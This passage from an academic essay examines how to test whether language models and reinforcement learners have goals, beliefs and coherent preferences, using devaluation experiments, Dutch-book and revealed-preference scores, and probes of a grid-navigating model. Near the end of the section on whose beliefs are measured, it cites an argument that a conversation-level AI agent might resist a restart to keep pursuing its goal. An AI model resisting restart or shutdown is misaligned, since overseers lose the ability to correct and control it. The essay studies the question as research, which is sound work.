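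The best explanation for the difference is that the rats combined two things they had learned at different times: that pressing the lever produces this kind of pellet, and that this kind of pellet is bad. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. The rats also couldn't have learned at the lever that pressing now led to something nasty, because no pellets came.

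Rats don't always manage this immediately. Hurley reports that rats with a new aversion to sugar immediately became less likely to approach the place where it arrived, but kept pressing the lever for it. They pressed less only after the experimenters had exposed them to the sugar again before the test. In some sense the rats already knew that they disliked it, but this knowledge hadn't yet affected their lever pressing.

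In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill (2001) counts this persistence as evidence that the rats have a purpose. In his simplified description, a rat returns to the lever, presses as vigorously as ever, encounters the sugar, avoids it and then stops pressing. If the rat had associated pressing with something unpleasant, it should have held back from the start. Butterfill concludes that the rat was pressing to get sugar it still wanted, not knowing that it had become averse to it. His description allows another explanation, because the lever delivers sugar during the test and the rat could learn then that pressing now has a bad result. He notes that the actual experiments had controls that he leaves out. Experimenters can rule out this explanation by letting the rat taste the sugar somewhere else and then testing it without any sugar.

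A habit would also produce persistence, so a tester who leaves out the second taste can't tell a rat that presses regardless of the outcome from one that hasn't learned that the outcome has changed. Even a clear pass shows only what Butterfill calls information-based but unreflective action. The rat acts for a purpose, but nothing suggests that it thinks of its reasons as reasons. Cherniak's conditions don't require it to.

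Long training can remove this sensitivity. In 1982, Adams let some rats earn 100 rewards by pressing and others 500. Devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewards but not after 500, so an action that begins as goal-directed can turn into a habit that looks the same. The effect is less reliable in people. Schulz and Scheuber cite five attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people through very long training, all of which failed. They also describe an experiment by Gillan and colleagues in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder more often kept responding for outcomes they had been told were worthless. The patients also knew less about which response earned which outcome, so their persistence may come from weak knowledge rather than strong habits.

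*Contingency degradation* tests the belief criterion by weakening the causal link between the action and the outcome. A common measure of the link is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets water in 5% of the seconds in which it presses a lever and never gets any otherwise. Then ΔP is 0.05. If the experimenter adds free water in 5% of the remaining seconds, ΔP falls to zero, although pressing produces water as often as before. When Lynn Hammond did this with thirsty rats in 1980, they pressed less. Rats that tracked only how often water followed pressing would have had no reason to press less.

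### Planning and stored values

Reinforcement learning offers a precise version of the contrast between goal-directed action and habit. A *model-based* system has a model of what its actions lead to and uses it to work out their value. For a single choice, the value of an action a is

V(a) = Σ_o P(o | a) × U(o)

where o ranges over the possible outcomes and U(o) is what each is worth now. A *model-free* system stores one number for each action, Q(a), and after each reward r moves it toward that reward:

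Q(a) ← Q(a) + α [r − Q(a)]

The learning rate α is between 0 and 1. The stored number reflects how rewarding the action has been but not which outcome it produced.

Suppose pushing a lever always produces a token worth 1 point, so that V and Q are both 1. The tester then makes the token worthless in another room. The planner puts the new U into its formula and gets V = 0 without touching the lever. The other system still has Q = 1 and will go on pushing. If the test lets it learn from unrewarded pushes with α = 0.1, Q will fall below one half after seven pushes, since 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. The two systems would therefore soon look alike in a test with feedback. With a machine, the tester can avoid this by switching learning off.

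Contingency degradation needs the same precaution. A system that stores values for both pressing and waiting will eventually learn that waiting yields as much reward, and will lose its preference for pressing without representing what either action causes. Hammond's result is therefore weaker evidence of a causal belief than it looks. It would be stronger evidence if the system saw the free outcomes while it couldn't act, and then chose correctly as soon as it could act again.

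Many researchers use the two-step task from the Centaur experiments instead of devaluation. In this task, a planner switches its first choice after a rare transition leads to a reward. Thomas Akam and co-authors showed in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (2015) that a sufficiently elaborate habit can imitate the planner. A system can use which of the two possible places it last reached, and whether it got a reward there, as a cue for its next choice.

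| Last trial | Next first choice |
|---|---|
| Reward at A | The option that usually leads to A |
| No reward at A | The option that usually leads to B |
| Reward at B | The option that usually leads to B |
| No reward at B | The option that usually leads to A |

With enough practice, a system can learn these four entries without representing where its choices lead, and it will switch after a rewarded rare transition just as a planner does. The tester can detect such a system by swapping the two options' usual destinations and letting it observe the swap before it chooses again. A planner will change its choices, but a system that follows the four entries will now end up in the wrong place.

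This limits what existing results show about machines. Schulz and Scheuber cite evidence that GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues trained a network with memory on the two-step task by a model-free method, fixed its weights, and found that it behaved like a planner. They took this to mean that the network had developed a second, model-based way of learning. They may be right, but without a change like the swap, it is hard to rule out that the network had learned a sophisticated habit. The model-free training doesn't show which of the two it learned.

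### Whether reinforcement learners act for goals

In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Patrick Butlin compares reinforcement learning with supervised learning, which trains a system to give the correct output for each input separately. He argues that both kinds of system meet Dretske's conditions, since both learn to produce outputs selectively in response to their inputs. But only reinforcement learning takes account of how an output affects what the system will encounter next. Butlin therefore counts reinforcement learners, but not supervised learners, as agents.

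Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement Learning and Artificial Agency*, argues that reinforcement learners in general have a minimal kind of agency, but that those that search ahead with a model of their environment can do something we may reasonably call acting for reasons. The planner in the lever example would meet this second description, but the system with only a stored number would not. Language models are hard to place in either group. Their initial training on text resembles supervised learning, but many then go through reinforcement learning that scores a whole run. A tester can't tell from this history alone which description a particular model satisfies.

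*Discovering Agents* (2022), by Zachary Kenton and co-authors, defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They represent a situation as a causal diagram that includes the rules by which one thing depends on another, so that a researcher can ask what would happen if a rule changed. In one example, a mouse on an icy floor goes left or right to look for cheese. If the cheese were usually on the other side, the mouse would go there instead. The definition therefore includes Heyes and Dickinson's belief criterion, which Hershberger's chicks fail as far as their running is concerned.

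The verdict depends on whether the system may adapt through retraining. If it may, the fixed rule "key, door, square" could count as an agent's policy, because training in a world without locked doors would have produced a different rule. Otherwise, the rule fails. Both tests are reasonable, but the first applies to the whole training process. A tester who wants to know what a system will do after its release needs the second, which applies to the trained system.

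### Devaluation for a language-model agent

Schulz and Scheuber propose a devaluation experiment for such agents. Two identical copies of an agent train by earning rewards for their responses to cues, one briefly and the other for much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, either by telling the copies or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling them, and then tests them without feedback. Another copy, which only reads about the training, serves as a comparison.

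The experiment compares two explanations of compulsive behaviour, but it also helps a tester separate habit from ignorance. If the agent keeps responding because it has only a weak record of which response earns which outcome, it should do so after both brief and long training, and should do badly when asked what each response earns. If its habit is too strong, it should persist only after long training and should answer the question correctly. The most informative step is to silence the pathway inside the network that links cues directly to responses, which should restore sensitivity to the outcome only if habit is the cause. The experimenter must first find such a pathway, however, and in some networks the goal-directed and habitual parts may be inseparable.

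Schulz and Scheuber warn that devaluation tasks are simple, so a system can solve them in many ways. Which explanations remain open depends on how the outcome is devalued. A model that is only continuing text will probably stop working for a token after reading that it has become worthless, because people in stories usually do. Passing such a test is therefore little evidence against the text explanation. It is some evidence against plain habit, since the system must connect the statement about the token with the action that earns it. When the agent finds out through rewards alone, nothing in its input describes the change.

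The route by which people learn something can matter even when their responses look the same. Olsson and Phelps taught three groups to fear a face. One group received a shock after seeing it, one watched somebody else receive a shock, and one was only told that a shock would follow. All three groups responded to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly to be seen consciously, the group that had only been told about the shock no longer responded. The routes may not differ in the same way in a language model, but a tester shouldn't assume that they are equivalent.

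Letting the agent find out for itself also has a drawback. If a program reports "0 points" in the conversation, the agent is still reading a description, though a less explicit one. The tester can avoid this only by changing the model's weights through rewards. The agent must then combine something it learned about the lever in one phase with something it learned about the token in another, as Cherniak's Smith failed to do with the match and the petrol. A failure may show only that this inference isn't feasible for the system, so testers should use both methods.

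Schulz and Scheuber ran a related experiment on contingency, using pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on what it did. Later, the copies that had had control learned a new task faster in all 16 pairs. If control had made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in 65,000 experiments. So the model was sensitive to whether its actions affected its rewards, and the effect lasted in its weights. Learning a new task faster doesn't meet the belief criterion, which requires the model to give up an action that has become pointless. The experiment also didn't include a copy that only read about the same history, which might have had the same effect.

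### A worked protocol

The following version puts the figure on the grid in front of a lever that it can push left or right. Pushing left produces a "mip" token half of the time, and pushing right produces a "dov" token half of the time. The tester uses invented names so that the model's training text contains little about them. Each token earns one point at a counter in another room. The test uses one lever because, if there were two, the figure might avoid one for being near something bad, much as Hurley's rats stopped approaching the place where the sugar arrived. A single lever produces both tokens, so only the direction of the push determines which one can appear. Dickinson and colleagues used a similar arrangement with rats.

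Before any devaluation, the tester uses rewards to train 20 copies separately until each pushes in both directions about equally often. The tester also checks, in separate conversations, that each copy can say which push produces which token. A copy that can't do this lacks the knowledge the test requires, so if it kept pushing for the devalued token, that would not be evidence of a habit.

In the next phase the figure is at the counter and can't reach the lever. Mip tokens now earn nothing for half of the copies, and dov tokens earn nothing for the other half. The remaining token still earns a point. Rewards in this phase update the copies' weights, and no message mentions that a token has lost its value. Afterwards the tester offers each copy a free choice between the tokens. If a copy takes the worthless one as often as the other, it hasn't registered the devaluation, and the tester should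 continue this phase before going on. The tester should write down the rule for how long to continue beforehand.

For the test, the tester fixes the weights, starts a new conversation and puts the figure back at the lever. Each copy makes one push and receives nothing. The score is the number of copies that push toward the token that still has value. Because every copy chooses between a devalued outcome and a valued one, a general loss of interest in pushing can't produce a high score. The tester runs other copies through the variations in the table.

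| Situation at the lever | Goal-directed agent | Habit | Text imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tokens have value | Pushes both ways about equally | Pushes both ways about equally | Pushes both ways about equally |
| Mip has lost its value through rewards alone | Mostly pushes right, for dov | Pushes both ways about equally | Pushes both ways about equally, since nothing in the text favours either |
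| A message says that mip is now worthless | Mostly pushes right | Pushes both ways about equally | Mostly pushes right, since a story would usually continue that way |
| Mip is worthless, and the figure has seen the lever move by itself and produce dov on the left and mip on the right | Mostly pushes left | Pushes both ways about equally | Depends on how the program describes the lever |
| Both have value, but the figure has seen that a free mip comes every turn and that it can't get more than one | Mostly pushes right, since pushing left adds nothing | Pushes both ways about equally | Depends on how the program describes the free tokens |

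The entries for the text imitator are guesses, which the tester should replace with forecasting models' predictions before the test. The fourth row also detects a system that follows a simpler rule, "avoid the direction that used to produce the bad token", which would give the right answer in the second and third rows. The last row belongs with the case of the useless key, which a later section discusses again.

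Some invented figures show how much the method of devaluation affects the evidence. Suppose that goal-directed copies push toward the valued token 85% of the time and habitual ones 50%, and that the pass mark is 15 out of 20. A goal-directed system will pass 93% of the time and a habitual one 2%, so a pass is about 45 times as likely from a goal-directed system. Now suppose that a text imitator pushes toward the valued token 80% of the time when a message announces the change, and 55% when it has to learn of the change through rewards. It will pass 80% of the time with the message and 5.5% without. A pass is therefore 17 times as likely from a goal-directed system as from an imitator when they learn through rewards, but only 1.2 times as likely when the tester announces the change.

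A system that passes the checks on the tokens but fails at the lever is probably acting out of habit, unless separate trials show that it can't combine what it learned in the two phases. The habit doesn't show that the system has no goals, since Adams's long-trained rats also acted out of habit but hadn't lost their desires. Repeating the test after much shorter training, or with a different pair of actions, would show how far the habit extends. A system that passes should face the same test in another setting, such as choosing between two suppliers, to find out whether its success is limited to one context, or one of Hurley's islands.

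The first test of a given copy is the most informative. A system trained on many devaluation tests may learn a cue for each result, as with the four entries in the two-step task, and then pass without working out what either push is for. The tester should therefore keep some changes out of training and use each only once on any copy that can still learn.

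## Testing whether beliefs and preferences hold together

Devaluation and contingency tests examine one belief and one desire at a time. A tester can also collect many of a system's answers and choices and check whether a single set of beliefs and preferences could explain them. Some consistency is necessary, as in Cherniak's condition, because nobody can predict what a system will do if it may act on either of two conflicting beliefs.

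A finite system can't be expected to keep all its beliefs and preferences consistent. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe two lower standards. Under Herbert Simon's *bounded rationality*, an agent takes the first option that is good enough. Under *bounded optimality*, it only has to do as well as any agent could with the same computing resources. An agent could meet either standard and still contradict itself where finding the contradiction would take more computation than it was worth.

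### Degrees of belief

Suppose a system assigns a 30% probability to the key being in the north-east corner, 40% to the north-west corner, and 30% to either corner. The last figure should be 70%. If the system trades on these numbers, an opponent can exploit it with tickets that pay $100 when a statement is true. The system buys a north-east ticket for $30 and a north-west ticket for $40, and sells an either-corner ticket for $30. It has spent $40 more than it received, and if either of its tickets wins, it owes the same $100 on the one it sold. Philosophers call a set of trades that guarantees a loss a *Dutch book*. Bruno de Finetti proved that an opponent can construct one exactly when the system's probabilities break the laws of probability.

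In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) uses this result to score language models without needing to know which answers are true. The score is the largest profit an opponent can guarantee per dollar of the tickets' face value, here 40/300, or about 0.13. It is also the smallest correction that would make the answers coherent, since at least one answer must change by at least 13.3 points. A score of zero means that some coherent set of probabilities fits the answers, though that set may be absurd.

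People break the laws of probability too, so a minimal standard can't require a score of zero. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, propose a more suitable test. It assumes that a model has one hidden degree of belief about each case, z, between 0 and 1, and that everything the model says and decides about that case reflects z imperfectly. If so, an observer who estimates z from some of the answers should be able to predict the others.

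The experiments used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model reads a patient's profile from an American health survey, and the unknown is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. The second uses transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf. In the third, the model reads about two versions of a social-science experiment, and the unknown is which version produced the higher average result.

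The researchers asked 16 questions about each case. Three are about how likely something is, and the model answers one with a number, one by choosing among five ranges, and one with a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 call for a decision. One is a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the remaining 12 state a rule in one of three ways. For example, the prompt may tell the model to screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, state that missing a case is four times as bad as a needless screening, or offer a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. All three call for a "yes" above 20%. In general, a ratio of r to 1 implies a threshold of 1/(r + 1), and the study used thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%.

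For each decision j, Smolin and Wilder assume that

logit Pr(yes | z) = α_j + β_j logit(z), with β_j > 0

where logit(z) is ln(z/(1 − z)), the logarithm of the odds. Because β_j is positive, a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. Without some such restriction, a single number could encode any pattern of answers and the fit would mean nothing. The model's reported probability varies around z, which puts the hidden belief on the same scale as the reports. To predict decisions under a rule or in a domain that the fit didn't include, they use a version with shared parameters,

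logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(τ_j)]

where τ_j is the threshold that the prompt implies. Take invented values of α = 0, β = 4 and z = 0.25. The model should say yes 99% of the time when the threshold is 10%, 76% of the time when it is 20%, and 16% of the time when it is 33.3%.

Smolin and Wilder tested nine models by fitting the equations on some cases and then, on other cases, predicting the decisions from the three likelihood answers and the likelihood answers from the decisions. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. For the best models, the predictions stayed accurate when the equations were fitted on two of the three ways of stating the rule and tested on the third, when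 they were fitted on two domains and tested on the remaining one, and when both changed at once. Adding a second hidden number didn't noticeably improve the predictions.

Weaker models often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent threshold. A model that gives a probability of 60% and then declines a bet at 2 to 1 may still have a settled belief. If it reliably accepts such bets above 70% and declines them below, its belief still predicts its choices, and the fault is in how it applies the rule. Smolin and Wilder partly explain the weaker models' behavior this way. Minimal rationality allows such faults unless they become so common that the belief no longer predicts anything.

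The results are good evidence that the best models have beliefs in the predictive sense, at least about questions with two possible answers. They are not evidence of goals, because the prompt supplied every rule and payoff, and a system with no goals would do just as well by applying them. An ordinary program could get a nearly perfect score by calculating the risk of kidney disease from age and blood pressure and comparing it with the stated threshold. Testers should also check how well the facts of the case predict the answers directly, because one hidden number would also summarise the answers of a model that said "yes" to everything about old patients. The changes of threshold are evidence against such a simple habit, because they call for different decisions about the same patient.

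Scores for weak models need extra caution because the study kept only cases in which all 16 answers were in a readable format. For Llama 3.1 70B, that was 63% of the Werewolf cases, so its score leaves out many of the cases where it did worst at following instructions.

To test a belief and a goal together, the tester has to leave the payoffs out of the prompt. On the grid, suppose that looking for the key in a corner adds 4 steps and that finding it there would save 10. A system whose goal is the shortest route should look only if it gives the key more than a 40% chance of being there. Moving the corner or the door changes these numbers, so the threshold depends on the layout and isn't stated in the prompt. The tester can infer the system's degree of belief from separate questions and use it to predict where the figure will go. If the predictions succeed across many layouts, both the belief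 and the goal have contributed to them.

### Preferences revealed by purchases

Economists infer preferences from what people buy. Suppose a system has 10 coins to spend on two goods. When the first good costs 1 coin and the second costs 2, it buys 2 of the first and 4 of the second. When the prices are swapped, it buys 4 of the first and 2 of the second. It spends all 10 coins each time. At the original prices, the second bundle would have cost only 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8 coins, so the system revealed that it prefers the first bundle. At the swapped prices, the first bundle would have cost 8 coins, so the system revealed the opposite preference. If the system always prefers more of these goods to less, no fixed set of preferences can produce both choices.

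Under the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*, if a chain of choices reveals that a system likes bundle x at least as much as bundle y, the system must never buy y when x costs strictly less. Sydney Afriat proved that choices obey the axiom exactly when some well-behaved utility function, one that always values more of a good, would produce them all. Andrews points out that a system that passes can't fail any further test of the same kind of rationality on the same choices.

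The *critical cost efficiency index* measures how serious the conflicts are. A rejected bundle counts as evidence only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the system spent, and the index is the upper limit of the values of e at which the conflicts disappear. In the example, a rejected bundle costs 8 coins out of 10, so both comparisons are excluded when e is below 0.8 and included when it is above. The index is therefore 0.8, which means the choices would make sense for a buyer who was willing to waste up to a fifth of the budget.

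*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) compares this index with others. The *money pump index* measures how much a trader could extract from the system. A trader who bought each bundle where it cost 8 coins and sold it to the system for 10 would make 4 coins on sales of 20, a score of 0.2. The *minimum cost index* measures the cheapest way to remove the conflict. Ignoring one of the two comparisons removes it, at a cost of 2 coins in 20, a score of 0.1. A tester should say which index a score comes from. The efficiency index can also equal 1, the score for full consistency, despite a conflict if a rejected bundle cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews shows that drawing the prices at random avoids this.

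These scores mean little until the tester has scored random choosers on the same budgets. In the example, a system that spends all its coins but picks a random point on each budget line contradicts itself only if it buys fewer than 3⅓ of the cheaper good both times. The chance of that is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9, so it passes 89% of the time. More budgets make the test harder to pass by chance. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) used 25 budgets in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, and 99.9% of their simulated random choosers broke the axiom.

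Besides random choice, a tester needs a simple fixed rule as a control. A program that always spends half its coins on each good will never contradict itself, since its purchases match those of a buyer whose utility is the product of the two quantities. It scores 1 for consistency without representing any goal. It also buys less of a good whenever the price rises, a pattern Chen and colleagues used to check that GPT-3.5's choices were reasonable. GPT-3.5 shifted its spending toward the cheaper good, which this program doesn't do, but an equally simple formula could.

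### What language models choose

Chen and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo to divide 100 points between two goods. Depending on the task, these were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for a stranger, or meat and tomatoes. They ran each task 100 times, with 25 decisions per run. The model's average consistency index was between 0.997 and 0.999 across the tasks, higher than the 0.963 to 0.985 averaged by the people they tested.

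The scores fell sharply when the researchers stated the same prices as points per unit instead of units per point. The average index dropped to about 0.9 for three kinds of choice and to 0.698 for dividing money with a stranger. It also dropped when the model had to choose from 11 listed options instead of naming its own division. People also became less consistent, but by a smaller amount.

Chen and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar wording may have led GPT-3.5 to fall back on common phrases such as "50–50 split". But a system that always split its points equally would be consistent, so this habit could lower the score only if it affected some choices and not others. A simpler possibility is that the model miscalculated what the bundles cost under the new wording. The tester could check this by asking for the costs alone, as in the subtasks that measured ability in the block-building experiments.

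GPT-3.5 is now old, and the evidence on its successors is mixed. Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues found widespread violations of the axioms of expected utility in 2026, with fewer in models that reasoned for longer. Good scores on beliefs and on purchases don't guarantee that the two fit together. Suppose a system can buy rain tickets, which each pay one coin if it rains, and dry tickets, which each pay one coin if it stays dry. With 10 coins, it buys 4 rain tickets at 2 coins each and 2 dry tickets at 1 coin each. With 100 coins and the prices reversed, it buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones. It passes the revealed-preference test, because it couldn't have afforded the second bundle with 10 coins. But if it dislikes risk and values a coin equally in any weather, the first purchase makes sense only if it thinks rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather, and the second only if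 it thinks dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain.

Federico Echenique and Kota Saito worked out a complete test for conflicts of this kind in 2015. Andrews doesn't know of anyone who has applied it to a language model. The test would suit someone who wants evidence about beliefs and desires at once, because the prompt doesn't have to supply either.

### Fitted utilities and wording

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and co-authors had language models choose between pairs of outcomes and used their choices to fit a utility to each outcome. They concluded that models form coherent value systems, and that more capable models have more coherent ones.

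Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, object that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is easy, and that real values should carry over to new cases. If a model prefers A to B, it should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took statements from the earlier study and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, forming a ladder of seven. For example, a ladder might describe a treatment that relieves more and more of a patient's pain. GPT-5.5 checked the order of the versions, and 100 of the 146 ladders were kept. The model being tested then chose between each version and 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, with the two options in both orders. A ladder passed against a given statement if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

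| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning helped every model, but the largest model did worse than the mid-sized one. This is evidence against the claim that coherence simply grows with capability, although it comes from one family of models. Andrews also considers that claim contested.

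The scores are weaker evidence of whether the models have preferences at all. A single small dip in win rate across the seven versions is enough to fail a model, which is much stricter than a minimal standard. If a system's seven win rates were all different and in random order, it would pass about once in 5,040 times, so even the smallest model was far from random in this sense. But a system that always picked the first option would have a win rate of exactly half for every version, and would therefore pass. For this reason, Ajayi and colleagues also measure the overall trend. A minimal test could check whether clear improvements usually raise the win rate, and use a system that always picks the first option as a control.

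The ladders change the outcomes themselves, whereas Chen and colleagues' second experiment changed only how prices were described. Andrews recommends putting each problem to the model in several wordings and counting any conflict as a violation. That is right if the tester claims that the model has a preference in general. If the preference holds in one wording but not in another, the tester can still make a narrower claim, such as that the model prefers cheaper bundles when the prompt states prices in units per point. Such a claim becomes useless once the tester has to posit a separate preference for every wording.

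### Whether language models can be rational enough

Simon Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that some incoherence is built into how language models work, because a model gives the answer that its probabilities make likely to come next, which differs from working out the best answer. Suppose a model is unsure of the chances that a key is in the north-east corner, the north-west corner, or either of the two. It gives a probability of 0.4 to a theory on which these chances are 30%, 40% and 70%, 0.3 to one on which they are 10%, 20% and 30%, and 0.3 to one on which they are 20%, 10% and 30%. If it gives the most probable answer when asked for each chance separately, it will answer 30%, 40% and 30%, the last because two theories with a combined probability of 0.6 agree on it. It will then have said that the key is less likely to be in one of the two corners than in the north-west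 corner alone, which is impossible.

If someone asks about each statement in a separate conversation and the model always gives its most probable answer, it will answer 30% for the north-east corner and 40% for the north-west. It will also answer 30% for "north-east or north-west", because two of the theories give that figure and their combined probability is 0.6. These are the answers that lost $40 to the opponent above. A person with the same uncertainty would average over the theories and get 21%, 25% and 46%, which are coherent.

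Preferences can be inconsistent in the same way. Goldstein imagines a model that divides its probability among four orderings of three options: 0.4 for A over B over C, and 0.2 each for B over C over A, C over A over B, and C over B over A. Its most probable answers rank A over B, B over C and C over A, each with a probability of 0.6. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap and repeatedly bring it back to the option it started with.

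The argument assumes that the model's probabilities for different sentences are consistent with what the sentences mean, and that they stay spread over several answers. Spreading them over enough orderings does not guarantee a cycle, although Goldstein says it does. Suppose a model chooses between any two options in proportion to fixed weights of 3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. Such choices can come from a spread over all six orderings, yet the most probable answers favour A over B, B over C and A over C, with no cycle. If the model samples its answers instead, 20% of sets of three independent choices form a cycle, not much less than the 25% for coin flips. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, under 2% do. How exploitable a model is therefore depends on how decisive its preferences are.

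Even where the argument works, it shows only that a model falls short of perfect rationality, as Cherniak expects every finite believer to. Goldstein accepts that people can have beliefs and desires despite some incoherence. He challenges a minimal standard by arguing that incoherence should be very common in language models, and that their token probabilities explain it better than a tendency to pursue goals with occasional errors. But all of a language model's outputs, sensible or foolish, follow from its token probabilities, so citing them doesn't compete with an explanation in terms of beliefs until somebody can predict those probabilities without mentioning beliefs.

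We have to measure how common the incoherence is, as Goldstein himself suggests. Smolin and Wilder's results are encouraging for the best models, because one hidden number predicted answers to 16 separate prompts. Their equations allow for random variation, so an opponent might still find Dutch books. Their prompts also asked the models to reason before each answer. A model that reasons first can compare several theories and average them, as the person in Goldstein's example does, so the spread in its first impressions may not carry over to its final answer.

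### Whose beliefs the test measures

Goldstein's exploitable model answers each question in a new conversation. If it could see its earlier answers of 30% and 40%, it might well say 70% for the two corners together. He therefore distinguishes the agent of the model from the agent of a context, which lasts for only one conversation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that revealed-preference theory assumes one agent makes all the choices. A tester who pools answers from many conversations has to specify which agent is making them.

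Smolin and Wilder measured how much a model's answers depend on the reasoning it has just written. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each of 30 cases five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning, which gave 750 answers from each model in each domain. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Decisions and probabilities generally predicted each other better when they followed the same reasoning, but they usually had some predictive value even when they followed different reasoning. A model seems to start each conversation with a similar rough estimate for a case, which its reasoning then raises or lowers.

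A persona, a character or role that the model adopts, is another candidate. Andrews suggests giving the model one role, such as a weather forecaster, for each batch of questions, because there is no reason to expect different roles to agree. But a role doesn't ensure consistency. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Wen found that roles such as "economist" made a model's purchases substantially less consistent. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 scored about the same whether they told it to be a child or an elderly person.

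| Whose beliefs | How to collect the answers | Another possible reason for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The model's | In separate conversations, without a role | Every conversation produces the same stock answer from the training text |
| One conversation's | One after another in the same conversation | The model copies or extends its earlier answers |
| A persona's | In separate conversations that begin with the same role | The model reproduces a familiar stereotype |

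To check for copying, the tester can edit the conversation. Suppose the model has read clues that favour the north-east corner and has answered 70%. The tester changes that answer to 20%, leaves the clues in place and asks where to send the figure. A model that only follows its earlier answer should send the figure elsewhere, while one that acts on the clues should still choose the north-east corner, perhaps after pointing out the mistake.

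The choice of agent also changes what a tester should expect after a restart. If a goal belongs to the model, it should reappear in the next conversation, and the system loses little by being interrupted. If the goal belongs to one conversation, the next may not share it. Goldstein argues that a conversation-level agent might resist a restart because nothing would be left to pursue its goal.

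## Looking for goals and plans inside the system

A program that always spends half its coins on each good makes the same purchases as a buyer with matching preferences, and the table that stores the route planner's answers gives the same routes as the planner. Someone who looks inside can tell each pair apart. The planner contains a single record of where the marked square is, and changing that record redirects every route at once, while redirecting the table means rewriting its entries one by one.

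Neural networks do not store goals and plans as labelled records, so researchers first have to find out what a network's activity represents, usually with probes. They can then change that activity and see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. Probes can give a clear result even when changing the activity has no clear effect on behaviour.

### A language model on a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, by Arghal, Chen and colleagues, combines tests of behaviour with probes. GPT-OSS-20B was told to reach the goal square of a grid in as few steps as possible, choosing one step at a time. It received each grid as text, with one symbol per square. The researchers generated 300 grids, ten for each combination of five sizes (7 by 7 to 15 by 15) and six wall densities, and ran the model ten times on each. They used a search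 program to find the shortest routes and scored the model by the share of its moves that were optimal.

Every move was optimal on open grids, compared with 66.6% of moves in the densest grids, which were mazes without loops. Only one of the four moves is optimal at each position in such a maze, so choosing moves at random would score 25%. The average share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest.

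The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it, exchanged its rows and columns, or swapped the start and the goal. These changes don't alter the length of the shortest route, and none significantly affected the model's performance. A memorised list of moves would have failed these tests, but the rule "step toward the goal unless a wall is in the way" would pass, since it works equally well in any orientation. That rule would also score 100% on open grids. The researchers compared the model with an optimal planner but not with a rule like this, so we can't tell how much of the score on moderately dense grids required planning.

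Three further layouts involved a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves led toward the key. The last layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it, and the model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on matching grids without a key (71.4% against 75.5%), but chance could easily explain a gap of that size.

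The 17% figure is enough to reject the fixed rule "key, door, square", which predicts a detour every time. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes overrides the goal in the prompt. If so, the text explanation is correct for only a minority of runs. The results don't rule out the conditional rule "if there is a locked door, fetch the key", because no layout had both a locked door and a shorter way round it. The instructions also told the model to fetch the key first if a door blocked its path. Its perfect record with the locked door is therefore weak evidence that it worked out what the key was for.

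The model meets Cherniak's general condition on grids it can see in full. It also meets negative rationality on these grids, except perhaps in the hardest mazes, where a third of its moves were not optimal. Its mistakes are concentrated on harder grids, as the feasibility condition predicts, although the researchers judged difficulty by size and walls rather than by testing the model's inferences separately. There is little evidence that the model chooses useful inferences, because the prompt supplied the most important one.

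GPT-OSS-20B did worst at using what it had already found out. In preliminary tests where squares stayed hidden until the figure came near them, it walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already discovered, even with a record of its past moves in the conversation. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also headed for known dead ends. The researchers suspect that the models lack the ability, because training on mathematics and code may not carry over to mazes. If so, the failures aren't evidence that GPT-OSS-20B lacks the goal, but they do limit the claim that it has the goal to grids where it needs no memory.

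### Reading a map and a plan

The researchers recorded the model's activity at three depths in the network, just before it began to reason and again just before it answered. They trained a probe to identify what a square contained from this activity and the square's coordinates. Running the probe on every square produces a map.

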